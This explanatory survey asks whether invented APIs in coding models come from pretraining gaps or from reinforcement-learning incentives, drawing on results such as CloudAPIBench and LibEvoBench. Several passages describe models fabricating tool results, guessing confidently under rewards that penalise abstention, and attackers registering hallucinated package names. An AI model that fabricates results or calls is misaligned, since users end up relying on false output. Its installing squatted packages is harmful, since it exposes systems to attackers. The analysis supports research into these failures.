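# Invented APIs in coding models: separating pretraining causes from reinforcement learning causes

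## What invented APIs are and which stages of training could cause them

An invented API is a package, function, endpoint, tool or parameter that a language model uses although it does not exist in the relevant library, service or tool list. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of names and arguments through which one program calls another. Coding models and coding agents (models that also run commands and edit files) invent APIs often enough that researchers have built benchmarks for the problem, which they usually call "hallucination". Some of these calls only crash a script, but an invented package name is a security risk because an attacker can register it and wait for someone to install the package. The cause is less clear. The model may have seen too little of the real interface during pretraining on public text and code, or later training may have rewarded such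 calls or failed to penalize them.

Invented package names are the best-known case. Nobody had published a package called `react-codeshift` on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, but 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions to install it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes claiming the name in January 2026 before an attacker could. He thinks the name is a blend of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

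A model can also invent a method for a real library. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Google's CodeGemma-7B. The model had to fetch upgrade details through a client for Microsoft's Azure cloud and called `get_latest_upgrade_details`, which doesn't exist in that client. The correct method was `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`.

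An agent may invent a whole tool or just a parameter of a real one. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent with no tools for the current time in Park Forest Village. The model calls a `get_current_time` function anyway and makes up the result. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) reports a case where Claude Opus 4.8, editing a file through the coding agent Pi, sent the correct old and new text but added a field, `requireUnique`, that Pi's edit tool does not have. Pi rejected the call.

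Published "hallucination" rates often include errors other than invented APIs. Jain and colleagues also count calls to a real but unsuitable method, and Yin and colleagues count the use of a real but irrelevant tool. A correct package import can also look like an invention, because the name in a Python import statement can differ from the name in the registry (the module `yaml` comes from the package PyYAML). Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, had to remove such cases from his earlier counts. He also checks whether a package existed when the model wrote its name, because someone may register that name later.

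### Recalling an API and reading a tool list

The evidence often mixes two situations that need separate explanations. In the Azure example, the prompt contained an import, a client object and a comment, so the method name had to come from the model's weights. In the Pi example, the prompt contained the answer. The harness (the program that offers the model tools, checks and runs its calls, and returns the results) had listed the edit tool with its schema, which declares the tool's name, parameters and types. A model that invents a field there has departed from the schema in its prompt, so a gap in its knowledge of the interface can't explain the error.

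The same error can occur in either situation. Jain and colleagues show CodeGemma-7B passing an argument called `LifecycleHookToken` to a common Amazon method that does not accept it. This resembles the `requireUnique` error, except that CodeGemma-7B had no schema to read. Both situations can also occur in a single agent run, as when the agent correctly calls a shell tool from its list but the script inside the call imports a package that does not exist.

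The two situations have different remedies. When a model has to recall an API, putting the documentation in the prompt lets it read the API instead. When it chooses from a tool list, constrained decoding can block every token that would break the declared schema. Ronacher explains that a tool call is just text in a learned format, so without this constraint only training keeps the model to the permitted fields. Constrained decoding does not prevent the bad import inside the script, because the whole script counts as one valid string under the schema. A model can also abstain from making a call, either by saying that no suitable tool is available or, in the case of recall, by saying that it does not know the API.

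### The stages of training

Training runs in stages, each starting from the weights produced by the previous one. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists the stages for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model: pretraining, a shorter "mid-training", imitation of example answers, preference optimisation, and two rounds of reinforcement learning. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at any point in this process. If an open model's checkpoints are published, outsiders can see when a behaviour appears during training, but they can't do this for most commercial models.

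Pretraining is by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text and code. *Olmo 3* (2025) used up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the main phase and another 100 billion in mid-training. Pretraining produces a base model, which is the model before any further training. Two properties of the data matter for APIs. API frequency is how often an API occurs in the training code, and the knowledge cutoff is the date after which the data contains little or nothing.

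Mathematically, some errors are expected at this stage even if the training data is flawless. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the model as a classifier that labels a string valid if the model gives it more than a threshold probability. The paper shows that the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, minus two correction terms that are small in the cases of interest. The classifier cannot do well on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. API names are only partly like birthdays. A model can learn their conventions (`get_`, `list_`, `delete_`), which is presumably why invented names look so plausible, but the developers' choice among plausible names is often arbitrary.

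Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers or example agent runs. It could teach the model the format of a tool call, the names of the tools in the examples, and the habit of always answering. If the examples call APIs that were rare in the base model's training data, SFT may also teach the model to write names it has no basis for. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on unfamiliar knowledge increased hallucination.

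Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Whether this reduces invented APIs depends on how raters judge the answers. Those who run the code will mark down an invented method, but those who skim may prefer the confident answer that contains it. Kalai and colleagues cite results in which preference methods reduced some kinds of hallucination, including common misconceptions.

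In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In agentic reinforcement learning, the model uses tools over several steps and receives a reward for the outcome. GRPO, a common method, compares each attempt's score with the scores of other attempts at the same task and applies the result to the whole attempt. A bad call in the middle of a successful attempt therefore gets the same credit as the rest of the attempt.

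How the reward scores abstention also matters. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, and abstention scores 0, so guessing is better however small *p* is. If a wrong answer instead scores −*c*, guessing is better only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1+*c*), which is 1/2 when *c* = 1. Coding agents usually get several tries, so a wrong guess may waste no more than one step.

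### Four candidate causes

The simplest possible cause is missing knowledge from pretraining. If the model rarely saw the real API, or the API appeared after the knowledge cutoff, the model makes up a name that fits the naming conventions. Jain and colleagues' work on cloud APIs is the natural test of this explanation.

A second possible cause is a reward that favours guessing over abstaining. The gap in knowledge may predate reinforcement learning, but this training has made the model less likely to abstain. Yin and colleagues look for a similar effect by measuring tool calls at successive checkpoints of reinforcement learning.

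A model can also learn tool names from a private training environment. Its developer trains it with a fixed set of in-house tools, and it later calls them in a harness that does not offer them. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, describes such calls in OpenAI's open-weight models, including calls to a tool named `apply_patch`, and objects to calling them hallucinations.

The last possible cause is training in a lenient environment that never penalises the errors. In such an environment the harness repairs an invalid call, ignores the fault, or responds as if the call were valid, whereas in a strict environment the call fails and returns an error. If adding a stray field never reduces the reward, training puts little pressure on the model to stop adding it. Ronacher offers this as an explanation for Claude's edit calls, but it is an unconfirmed hypothesis.

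Each cause predicts a different pattern:

| Candidate cause | Does the rate fall as API frequency rises? | Already in the base model? | Does it rise during reinforcement learning? | Do the names match training tools? | Does it depend on how strict the environment was? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Yes | Yes | Not for this reason | No, they resemble public APIs | No |
| Reward for guessing | Yes, guesses fall where knowledge is thin | Wrong names yes, but with more hesitation | Yes, while abstention falls | No | Only if a failed call costs reward |
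| Tool names from training | No, public code is irrelevant | No | Yes, or already in SFT | Yes | No, the calls were valid there |
| Lenient environment | No | Rarely | Yes | Not exactly; expect variants and additions | Yes |

No single column is enough to identify the cause. A rise in invented APIs during reinforcement learning fits three of the four rows, and a fall in them as API frequency increases fits two. Outsiders also cannot run a closed model's base model or change its training environment, though they can estimate API frequency from public code and sometimes guess at the model's training tools.

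The base-model column is hard to measure even for open models, because a base model has not learned to answer in the tool-call format. A poor result may reflect only the format. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) met this problem with factual questions in *The Alignment Paradox*. When they gave post-trained models the same bare prompts as the base models, part of the measured difference disappeared. For Mistral-7B, confident errors fell from 25.9 times the base model's count to 13.7 times. The prompt, sampling and harness also have to stay the same across checkpoints, because hallucinations can arise at inference, when the finished model runs (*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2026).

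### Origin, amplification and failure to remove

More than one of the causes in the table can contribute to the same invented API. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces, so it depends on what the model learned to write in earlier stages. For example, it can reward a wrong method name that the base model writes in one attempt out of twenty, but not one that the base model never writes.

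Researchers disagree about how far this goes. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews results on both sides. In some, a base model with enough attempts recovers most of what its reinforcement-trained successor can do, which suggests that training only changed how often the model used behaviours it already had. In others, models learned combinations of skills that they had not produced before. Qu's own experiments with three small models support a position between these two: a model that had mastered every component still failed to improve if it never produced a complete solution during training. Invented APIs seem to meet this condition easily. `requireUnique` is an ordinary name used where such a name would be expected, and any competent code model could produce it now and then. The private tool names are harder to explain, but the model can copy them from the list of tools in the training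 prompt, and the reward then fixes them in its weights.

*Select and Improve* (2026) uses "amplification" to mean that a pattern appears much more often after reinforcement learning than before. The amplified pattern need not be the best one or the one that was most common at first. *Echo Chamber* (2025) reports training runs on models pretrained on a mix of two styles of mathematical solution. In one run, the rarer style became dominant within the first epoch. In another, with a different mix, the model came to use one style almost exclusively while its accuracy fell.

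Amplification can also raise a model's confidence in its wrong answers without greatly changing their number. Huang and colleagues asked base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions. Mistral-7B's wrong answers rose by about a fifth after post-training, from 10,622 to 12,971, but wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 rose from 97 to 1,366. The study did not test package names, but if they behave the same way, a base model that spreads its probability over many wrong names could become one that repeats a single wrong name, which would be easier for an attacker to exploit.

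Atmakuru and Goyal come closest to showing how reward does this. They trained six open models on factual questions, rewarded only the final answer, and tracked false statements that the models had made before reaching a correct answer. Recall of those statements rose by 4.83 points on average, against 0.17 for comparable statements from questions outside the training set. The models picked up the falsehoods they had retracted about as strongly as the rest. The probe was mostly multiple choice, so it measures recognition better than free writing, and none of the statements concerned APIs. Still, something similar could happen with agents. Suppose an agent calls a missing tool, reads the error, corrects itself and finishes the task. If the reward depends only on the outcome, it may reinforce the invented call even though the environment returned an error.

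Asking which stage caused an invented API can mean asking where the behaviour originated, what amplified it, or what failed to remove it. Kalai and colleagues similarly attribute hallucinations to pretraining and their survival to the way developers grade models afterwards. Suppose a model invents a name for a rare Azure method. The name may originate in pretraining, become more frequent because reinforcement learning favoured any call over none, and survive because no later stage checked names against the real library. Developers could address the origin by adding documentation to the training data, the amplification by rewarding abstention, and the survival by adding a check that reduces the model's reward for invented names. Fixing any one of these could still leave invented calls from the other two.

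## Cloud APIs: errors rise as the API becomes rarer in training data

If models invent APIs because they lack knowledge, they should get common APIs right and rare ones wrong. In July 2024, Jain and colleagues tested this prediction against API counts from a training corpus, apparently for the first time. Their benchmark, CloudAPIBench, consists of 622 short Python tasks, each requiring one method from the client libraries of Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure. Each task is an unfinished program that imports the library, creates a client object, includes a comment such as "Mark blobs or snapshots for deletion", and stops just before the method name. The model has to supply the call, here `delete_blobs`.

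The counts come from The Stack v2, one of the largest open collections of source code. Jain and colleagues selected the files about AWS or Azure and counted how often each method's name appeared in a call or a definition. They classified methods with up to 10 appearances as low frequency, 11 to 100 as medium, and more than 100 as high.

An answer is valid if Python can bind the model's call to a stub of the real method, which is a dummy function with the same name and arguments. Calls to invented methods fail this test, as do calls to real methods that include an argument the method doesn't accept or omit one it requires.

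| Model | Valid calls, high frequency | Medium | Low | Low-frequency tasks with a non-existent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma-7B | 87.80% | 52.67% | 12.36% | 47% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.78% | 57.33% | 24.72% | 42% |
| Granite-Code-20B | 87.80% | 69.33% | 32.21% | 40% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.24% | 70.00% | 34.83% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% | 33% |

The last column is each model's failure rate multiplied by the share of its failures that involved a nonexistent method. The other failures were wrong arguments (roughly a quarter to a third of the total) and calls to a real but unsuitable method.

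Larger models did better, and the improvement was greater for rarer methods. Between the 1.3B and 33B versions of DeepSeekCoder, the share of valid calls rose from 79% to 90% for high-frequency methods and from 5% to 35% for low-frequency ones. General coding skill did not guarantee valid calls to rare methods. GPT-4o solved 90% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of small programming exercises, but wrote a valid call for fewer than 40% of the low-frequency methods.

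Wrong arguments alone can't explain the rise in failures in the table, because invented methods also became more common at low frequency. Jain and colleagues broke failures down by type only for low-frequency methods, but the total failure rate gives an upper limit for high-frequency ones. StarCoder2-15B failed 11% of high-frequency tasks for any reason, so it invented a method in at most 11% of them, compared with 42% at low frequency. For GPT-4o, the figures are at most 6% and 33%.

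### What a base model and GPT-4o can show

StarCoder2-15B is a base model, so a reward for guessing, private training tools or a lenient environment can't explain its errors. Pretraining alone is enough to produce invented methods at a high rate. The test format is also fair to a base model, which is unusual in this field, because pretraining teaches a model to continue a half-written file. Because StarCoder2 was trained on The Stack v2, the counts describe roughly what it saw, but they are only an estimate for GPT-4o.

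GPT-4o went through post-training, but its share of valid calls still falls by 55 points from high-frequency to low-frequency APIs, compared with 64 points for StarCoder2-15B. Post-training therefore did not close the gap. It may have narrowed or widened it, but outsiders can't run GPT-4o's base model to check. Comparing GPT-4o with StarCoder2-15B can't isolate the effect either, because the two models differ in size and data as well as in post-training.

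The test also gave GPT-4o no chance to abstain, because its instructions were to write a single API call and nothing else. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that reinforcement learning had made more likely to guess from one that would have admitted ignorance if allowed. Jain and colleagues did find that low confidence, measured as the lowest probability among the tokens of the method name, was associated with invalid calls in a range of models. A model could in principle learn to abstain when its confidence is low.

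### Rare or just difficult?

Rare methods might be harder for reasons other than their rarity. Jain and colleagues guarded against one such reason by balancing the number of required arguments within each frequency class. They did not control for age, and new methods are usually rare. This matters little for deciding which training stage is responsible, because whether the problem is rarity or newness, the model saw too little of the method in pretraining.

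A bigger worry is that some method names are easy to guess. The paper counts methods by name, and many AWS services share names such as `tag_resource`. Unless the paper's heuristics caught these cases, such methods would look more common than they are. Because models can also guess their names easily, they would make errors seem to fall more steeply with frequency than they do.

The best evidence against difficulty as the main cause comes from adding documentation to the prompt. Without documentation, the small StarCoder2-3B wrote valid calls in 41.80% of all tasks. When Jain and colleagues added the correct method's specification (its name and a list of its arguments), the rate rose to 86.82%. The full documentation, about thirteen times as long, raised it by only two more percentage points.

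Those are averages over all frequencies, but they imply a minimum for the rare methods. The published percentages correspond to 267 low-frequency tasks out of 622. Even if the model got all the other tasks right, it must have written valid calls in at least 69% of the low-frequency ones with documentation, compared with 12% without it. The model could therefore write valid calls to most of the rare methods when it could read how to call them.

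Some of the missing knowledge concerned arguments rather than names. With the method's name alone in the prompt, StarCoder2-3B reached only 52.73%, so it often got the arguments wrong even with the right method. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) reports a similar weakness in three models, which rarely wrote the exact signatures of APIs from two libraries, ndonnx and numba-cuda, when given the APIs' names.

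A documentation test shows what information is enough to prevent an error, but does not by itself establish what caused it. A model that had learned to guess during reinforcement learning would also do better with the documentation. StarCoder2 had no reinforcement learning, so its errors can safely be attributed to missing knowledge.

*NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a post-trained model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, on 1,670 tasks covering 856 APIs that were new or had changed since December 2023. Supplying the API's name cut the share of tasks in which the model chose the wrong API from 83.1% to 41.9%. The starting figure is high by design, because the benchmark includes only tasks that the model had failed three times without documentation. Both figures count wrong choices of real APIs as well as invented ones. The 41.9% is more surprising, because the correct name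 was in the prompt.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on other APIs. This helped substantially when the task included documentation for the API, and very little when it didn't. Fine-tuning of this kind seems to teach a model how to apply documentation it is given.

Documentation can cause errors too. When Jain and colleagues supplied one document that was the right one only half the time, GPT-4o's valid calls on high-frequency methods fell from 93.66% to 54.63%. The model could already call these methods correctly, and the wrong document caused the errors. In an agent that searches documentation itself, such errors could easily be mistaken for gaps in pretraining. Looking up documentation only when the first attempt named a non-existent method or showed low confidence avoided most of these errors. GPT-4o's valid calls then reached 94.15% on high-frequency methods and 55.43% on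 low-frequency ones.

### Private code at Huawei

A company's internal code should be the rarest of all, since public training data presumably doesn't contain it. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on 200 snippets from an internal Huawei project. Half the snippets needed a call to a third-party library, and the other half needed a call to the project's own code. On average, the models hallucinated 12.75% of the library calls and 85.25% of the project calls. Both figures include misuse of real APIs, so the rates of invention are lower. The models were also small even for 2025, with between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, and the paper gives no count of how often the library APIs occur in public code.

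One such wrong guess comes from a public Java project in which the class `Reaction` has the methods `setReact` and `willReact`. The correct call was `willReact`, but CodeLlama-7B wrote `getReact`, which does not exist. The guess was sensible because a Java `set` method usually has a matching `get` method, but the project's developer had not followed that convention.

When Chen and colleagues listed valid APIs in the prompt for the Huawei tasks, the models still hallucinated 44% of the time on average. Missing API names can't explain those errors. The models may have chosen poorly from the list, or patterns learned from public code may have overridden it. The paper's remedy combines more information about the project with constrained decoding of method names. It cut the share of hallucinated APIs by 73.56% compared with ordinary retrieval on a benchmark of 416 samples from public Java projects.

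### Why facts seen once set a floor

The link between birthdays that appear once in training and a base model's errors should hold to some extent for rare APIs too. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives this link from the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose someone has read many API calls and wants to estimate the chance that the next one uses a method they haven't seen. A good estimate is the fraction of calls so far whose method has appeared exactly once. If that fraction is 5%, the next call has about a 5% chance of using an unseen method.

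A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match real frequencies, gives unseen methods about 5% of its probability in total. Because it can't distinguish the real unseen names from the plausible fake ones, which far outnumber them, nearly all of that 5% goes to methods that don't exist.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". With at least 99% probability, the model's error rate is no lower than

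*s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *N* is the number of training examples and *s* is the fraction of them whose prompt appears exactly once with an answer. *E* is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any prompt, and *δ* measures how far the model is from being calibrated.

In a hypothetical corpus of 100 million examples, each example pairs a comment with the call that carries it out, and each method has one fixed comment. Five million methods appear once, and another million appear 95 times each. The methods seen once account for 5% of calls, so *s* is 5%, although they make up 83% of methods. If every comment has at least 1,000 plausible wrong answers, the *E* term subtracts 0.2 points and the *N* term about 1.5, which leaves a floor of 3.3% for a perfectly calibrated model. With only one million examples in the same proportions, the *N* term would be nearly 12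 points and the formula would give no floor.

The 3.3% floor is consistent with failure rates above 60% on CloudAPIBench. The floor applies to calls that occur in the same proportions as in training, while CloudAPIBench by design takes 43% of its tasks from the rarest group.

The theorem assumes that training examples are correct and independent, and that the right answer to each prompt is a random choice unrelated to other answers. Naming conventions break the last assumption. The name of `send_dtmf_tones`, a low-frequency Azure method, follows almost directly from the comment "Send DTMF tones to the current call", so a model can have a lower error rate on such methods than the theorem's minimum. The other assumptions fail in ways that raise the error rate, because public code contains mistakes and libraries change after the knowledge cutoff.

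The argument also doesn't explain many of the failures on CloudAPIBench. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that tend to appear more than once in training. StarCoder2-15B failed 43% of the medium-frequency tasks, whose methods appear 11 to 100 times, and GPT-4o failed 21%. Kalai and Vempala mention limited capacity as another possible cause, since a model's parameters have to store many other things. Consistent with this, DeepSeekCoder's share of valid calls at medium frequency rose from 23% in the 1.3B model to 70% in the 33B model.

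A model may also store an API in a form that it can't easily use. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes training models on signature listings for the Python library cyclopts until, judging by the training loss, they had memorised the listings. When asked which parameter came in a given position, a 4B model answered correctly 2.7% of the time. The test format may explain some of the errors, because small base models in the same paper also struggled when told to set only the second parameter of a call. Still, a failed call is weak evidence that an API was absent from the training data.

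Post-trained models can fall below the theorem's minimum error rate. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, but later training doesn't have to preserve it. GPT-4 was less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after reinforcement learning than before. A model that said "I don't know" whenever it was unsure would make few errors and would not be calibrated in the theorem's sense. So the theorem helps to explain StarCoder2's errors on the rarest methods, but GPT-4o's errors were avoidable in principle. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that invents a tool when its prompt lists the real ones. Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical argument that models must contradict a source they have been given, since anyone can check the output against it.

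CloudAPIBench is observational because Jain and colleagues measured how often APIs appeared in training data but could not change it. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) did vary frequency, using film records instead of APIs. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 records at a time and varied the share that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The two were also positively related in language models fine-tuned on biographies. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40%. If this carries over to code, developers could reduce invented APIs by repeating some of the documentation in the training data, but Miao and Kearns tested neither APIs nor full-scale pretraining.

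### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published CloudAPIBench results for models from 2025 or 2026. GPT-4o's scores are more than two years old, and current models may well have seen more of these methods in training.

The most closely related recent evidence is mixed. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5, on 300 tasks with fast-changing Python frameworks such as LangChain. A pipeline that supplied current documentation reduced library errors by between 38.1% and 54.6%, but it also compiled the code and repaired faults, so the reduction can't be attributed to documentation alone. The study first examined 100 files from Mistral and DeepSeek models. Of their 228 import errors, only 28 involved something that did not exist, while 93 involved real components imported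 from the wrong place. LangChain is popular, so popularity is little protection against import errors when a library's components move often.

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on three Python benchmarks and found non-existent library features in 8.1% to 40% of responses. Most of these models are older than GPT-4o, and the count includes type errors, some of which come from misusing real functions. Neither study recorded how often the APIs occur in training code, so it is unknown how steeply errors rise in current models as APIs become rarer.

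## Library versions: what models write after their knowledge cutoff

Release dates offer another test of the missing-knowledge explanation, and this one doesn't require access to the training data. If a library's interface changed on a known date, a model whose pretraining data ends before that date can't have learned the new functions in pretraining. If missing knowledge is the cause, the model should call the older functions correctly and get the newer ones wrong.

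Some wrong calls in this test use real functions. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from PyTorch, a machine-learning library. In June 2021, version 1.9 deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`, which means that developers should stop using the old function because a later version will remove it. A model that still writes `torch.lstsq` makes a deprecated call, which works until the removal. A model that writes `torch.linalg.lstsq` for a project that has to stay on version 1.2, from 2019, makes a wrong-version call, because the function doesn't exist in that version. Only a call to a name like `torch.solve_lstsq`, which has never existed in any version, is an invented API in the narrow sense. A deprecated or wrong-version call shows that the model learned a real interface.

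### Success rates before and after the cutoff

*RustEvo²* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) directly compared how well ten models handle API changes made before and after their knowledge cutoffs. It used programming tasks based on 588 API changes in the programming language Rust and 15 of its popular packages. Rust suits this comparison because a new version appears about every six weeks. The models solved 56.1% of the tasks when the API had changed before their cutoff and 32.5% when it had changed afterwards.

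Missing knowledge would cause such a gap, but the newer tasks may also have been harder. Retrieved documentation raised success on the after-cutoff tasks by 13.5% on average. Even if that means percentage points, the models would have reached only about 46%, less than they managed on older APIs without documentation. Success also varied with the kind of change, averaging 65.8% on newly stable APIs but 38.0% on behavioural changes, where a function keeps its name and arguments but does something different. A model can fail a behavioural-change task while calling a real function with valid arguments, so the gap doesn't measure how often models invent APIs.

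One of the paper's examples is the Rust method `first_chunk_mut`, which returns the first few elements of a slice as an array of fixed length. It became stable in Rust 1.77.0, in March 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a stated cutoff of April 2024. The candidate causes predict different code for a task that needs this method:

| Candidate cause | What the model would write |
|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Older code that does the same job, or a made-up name that follows Rust's conventions, such as `first_array_mut` |
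| Reward for guessing | The made-up name, with no sign of doubt |
| Tool names from training | A call to a helper that existed in the training environment but not in this project |
| Lenient environment | The right method with a fault that training never penalised, such as `first_chunk_mut(4)` instead of `first_chunk_mut::<4>()` |

Claude wrote the older code, which checked the length by hand and then used an unsafe pointer cast. When Liang and colleagues told it about the new method, it used the method correctly. This is consistent with missing knowledge, although the method became stable shortly before the cutoff, so the task would count as "before". Liang and colleagues suggest that models favour the patterns that appeared most often in training, and a month of new code is very little compared with years of older code.

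Claude's code also worked, and it contained no invented API. A training environment that only checked whether the program ran would have rewarded it.

### How many of the names never existed

To count inventions separately, researchers need a record of what each version of a library contained. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) provides one for 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. In its coding task, the model sees part of a real GitHub project, the required library version, and a description of the missing function with its name removed, and must supply the call. In an identification task, the model gets the description and the module's path but no surrounding code.

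The table gives results for PyTorch functions that changed over the period, as percentages of all answers. The models worked without tools or extended reasoning.

| Model | Coding: correct | Real but wrong function | Function from another version | Name never existed | Identification: name never existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62.9 | 20.1 | 0.1 | 15.6 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 67.8 | 15.1 | 0.5 | 15.9 | 34.2 |
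| GPT-5.5 | 90.4 | 5.1 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.1 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.8 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 62.6 | 17.4 | 0.4 | 18.3 | 33.8 |

Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models mostly confuse real functions rather than fabricate new ones. The PyTorch figures only partly support this. In the identification task, most of the tested models more often gave a name that never existed than a real but wrong one. Some of the names counted as nonexistent may be real, because the record covers only the nine or ten most-used versions of each library.

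Newer models generally invent fewer names, but in the coding task Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented names in 11.8% of its answers, up from 7.7% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. In the identification task, the rate fell from 14.9% to 9.7%.

Functions from other versions hardly appear in the table, but parameters from other versions are common. When models had to write out a function's full signature from memory, generally 6% to 14% of the parameters came from a different version, and 7% to 42% had never existed. Some parameters counted as nonexistent may be valid, since a Python function can accept named arguments that its signature does not list. Models invented far fewer parameters when writing code. For GPT-4.1 on PyTorch, invented parameters made up 27.0% of those in signatures and 3.7% of those in code, possibly because a model writing code can leave out optional parameters it might get wrong.

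Whether a model writes a deprecated call depends heavily on the surrounding code. Wang and colleagues gave 28,125 unfinished functions from public Python projects to seven models, the largest of which was GPT-3.5. Of each model's completions that used either the deprecated API or its replacement, 25% to 38% used the deprecated one. That share was 70% to 90% if the original function had used the old API, and 9% to 18% if it had used the new one. The same model could therefore write either call, so a deprecated call doesn't prove that the model never learned the replacement.

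*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested models for version errors on 328 problems, using library versions from 2014 to 2023 so that they would fall within most of the models' training windows. The best models still solved only about half. In one problem, GPT-4o mini had to draw a plot with seaborn 0.13.0 and passed the argument `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

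Those models are now old, but newer ones make similar errors. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* describes a test set built from tasks where GPT-5.4's code failed under an old version of a library, a new one, or both.

 Because *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) leaves out every task that GPT-5.4 passed under both versions, it can't show how common such failures are.

### Recent APIs are also rare

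A function released shortly before the cutoff has had little time to spread through public code, so recent APIs are usually rare too. On cloud APIs, rarity alone was associated with a steep rise in errors. Comparing APIs from before and after the cutoff can therefore make an effect of rarity look like an effect of release date.

Cipollone and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (stated cutoff August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (December 2025), whose cutoffs are all later than every library version in the benchmark. These models still did worse on functions that had changed than on stable ones, and the gap grew towards the newest versions. For models whose cutoff fell within the period the benchmark covers, scores on changed functions dropped by 4.8 points across versions released before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it, so more than a third of the decline came before the cutoff.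 Scores on stable functions stayed flat throughout.

The paper attributes the decline to how much code for each version had accumulated by training time. This is plausible, but Cipollone and colleagues did not count that code. Separating the effect of rarity from the effect of date would require comparing old and new APIs that appear equally often in a model's training data. Without that comparison, a gradual decline with no sharp step at the cutoff is not evidence against missing knowledge as a cause.

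A model's stated cutoff is only approximate. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that the effective cutoff for a particular source often differs drastically from the reported one, because new web crawls contain a lot of old material and deduplication handles near-identical copies badly. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that many models show several knowledge boundaries, which correspond to different phases of training. A model may therefore correctly call a function released after its pretraining data ends, because the function appeared in its post-training examples.

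### Search, documentation and later training

Tools for running code or searching the web may mask gaps in an agent's knowledge. When Misra and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the errors from a visible test, its success rate on the hidden tests rose from 48.5% to 63.4%. But a model may not use the tools it has. Cipollone and colleagues offered Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool on 16,444 PyTorch tasks, each stating the required version, and it never searched. They think models don't detect when an API has changed. Post-training may also have taught Claude to answer short completion tasks directly. The test can't distinguish these explanations.

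Putting the update in the prompt doesn't always work either, because it may conflict with what the model learned earlier. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang et al., 2026) gave 11 older models descriptions of 270 real API updates. On average, 74.64% of the resulting programs adopted the update at least in part, and 42.55% of those ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.36%. Among the programs that did not adopt the update, 16.4% used the old API, and others contained invented ones.

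Liu and colleagues tested the effect of adding a function's signature to a prompt that already contained usage examples. The model's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.4% for functions whose signature had changed, but only from 68.5% to 69.1% for new functions. One possible reason is that the weights contain no older signature for a new function that could conflict with the one in the prompt.

Reinforcement learning can make a model follow such updates more reliably. *ReCode* (Wu, Yao et al., 2025) trained two 7B coding models on about 2,000 examples. Each contained old code and a description of an API update, and the model had to rewrite the code for the new version. The test used different tasks and a separate set of synthetic updates, which the models could not have seen in pretraining. With the update in the prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct solved 67.3% of the test tasks before reinforcement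 learning and 78.7% afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised its score only to 69.4%. DeepSeek-Coder improved from 59.1% to 63.6% with reinforcement learning but fell to 53.4% with supervised fine-tuning.

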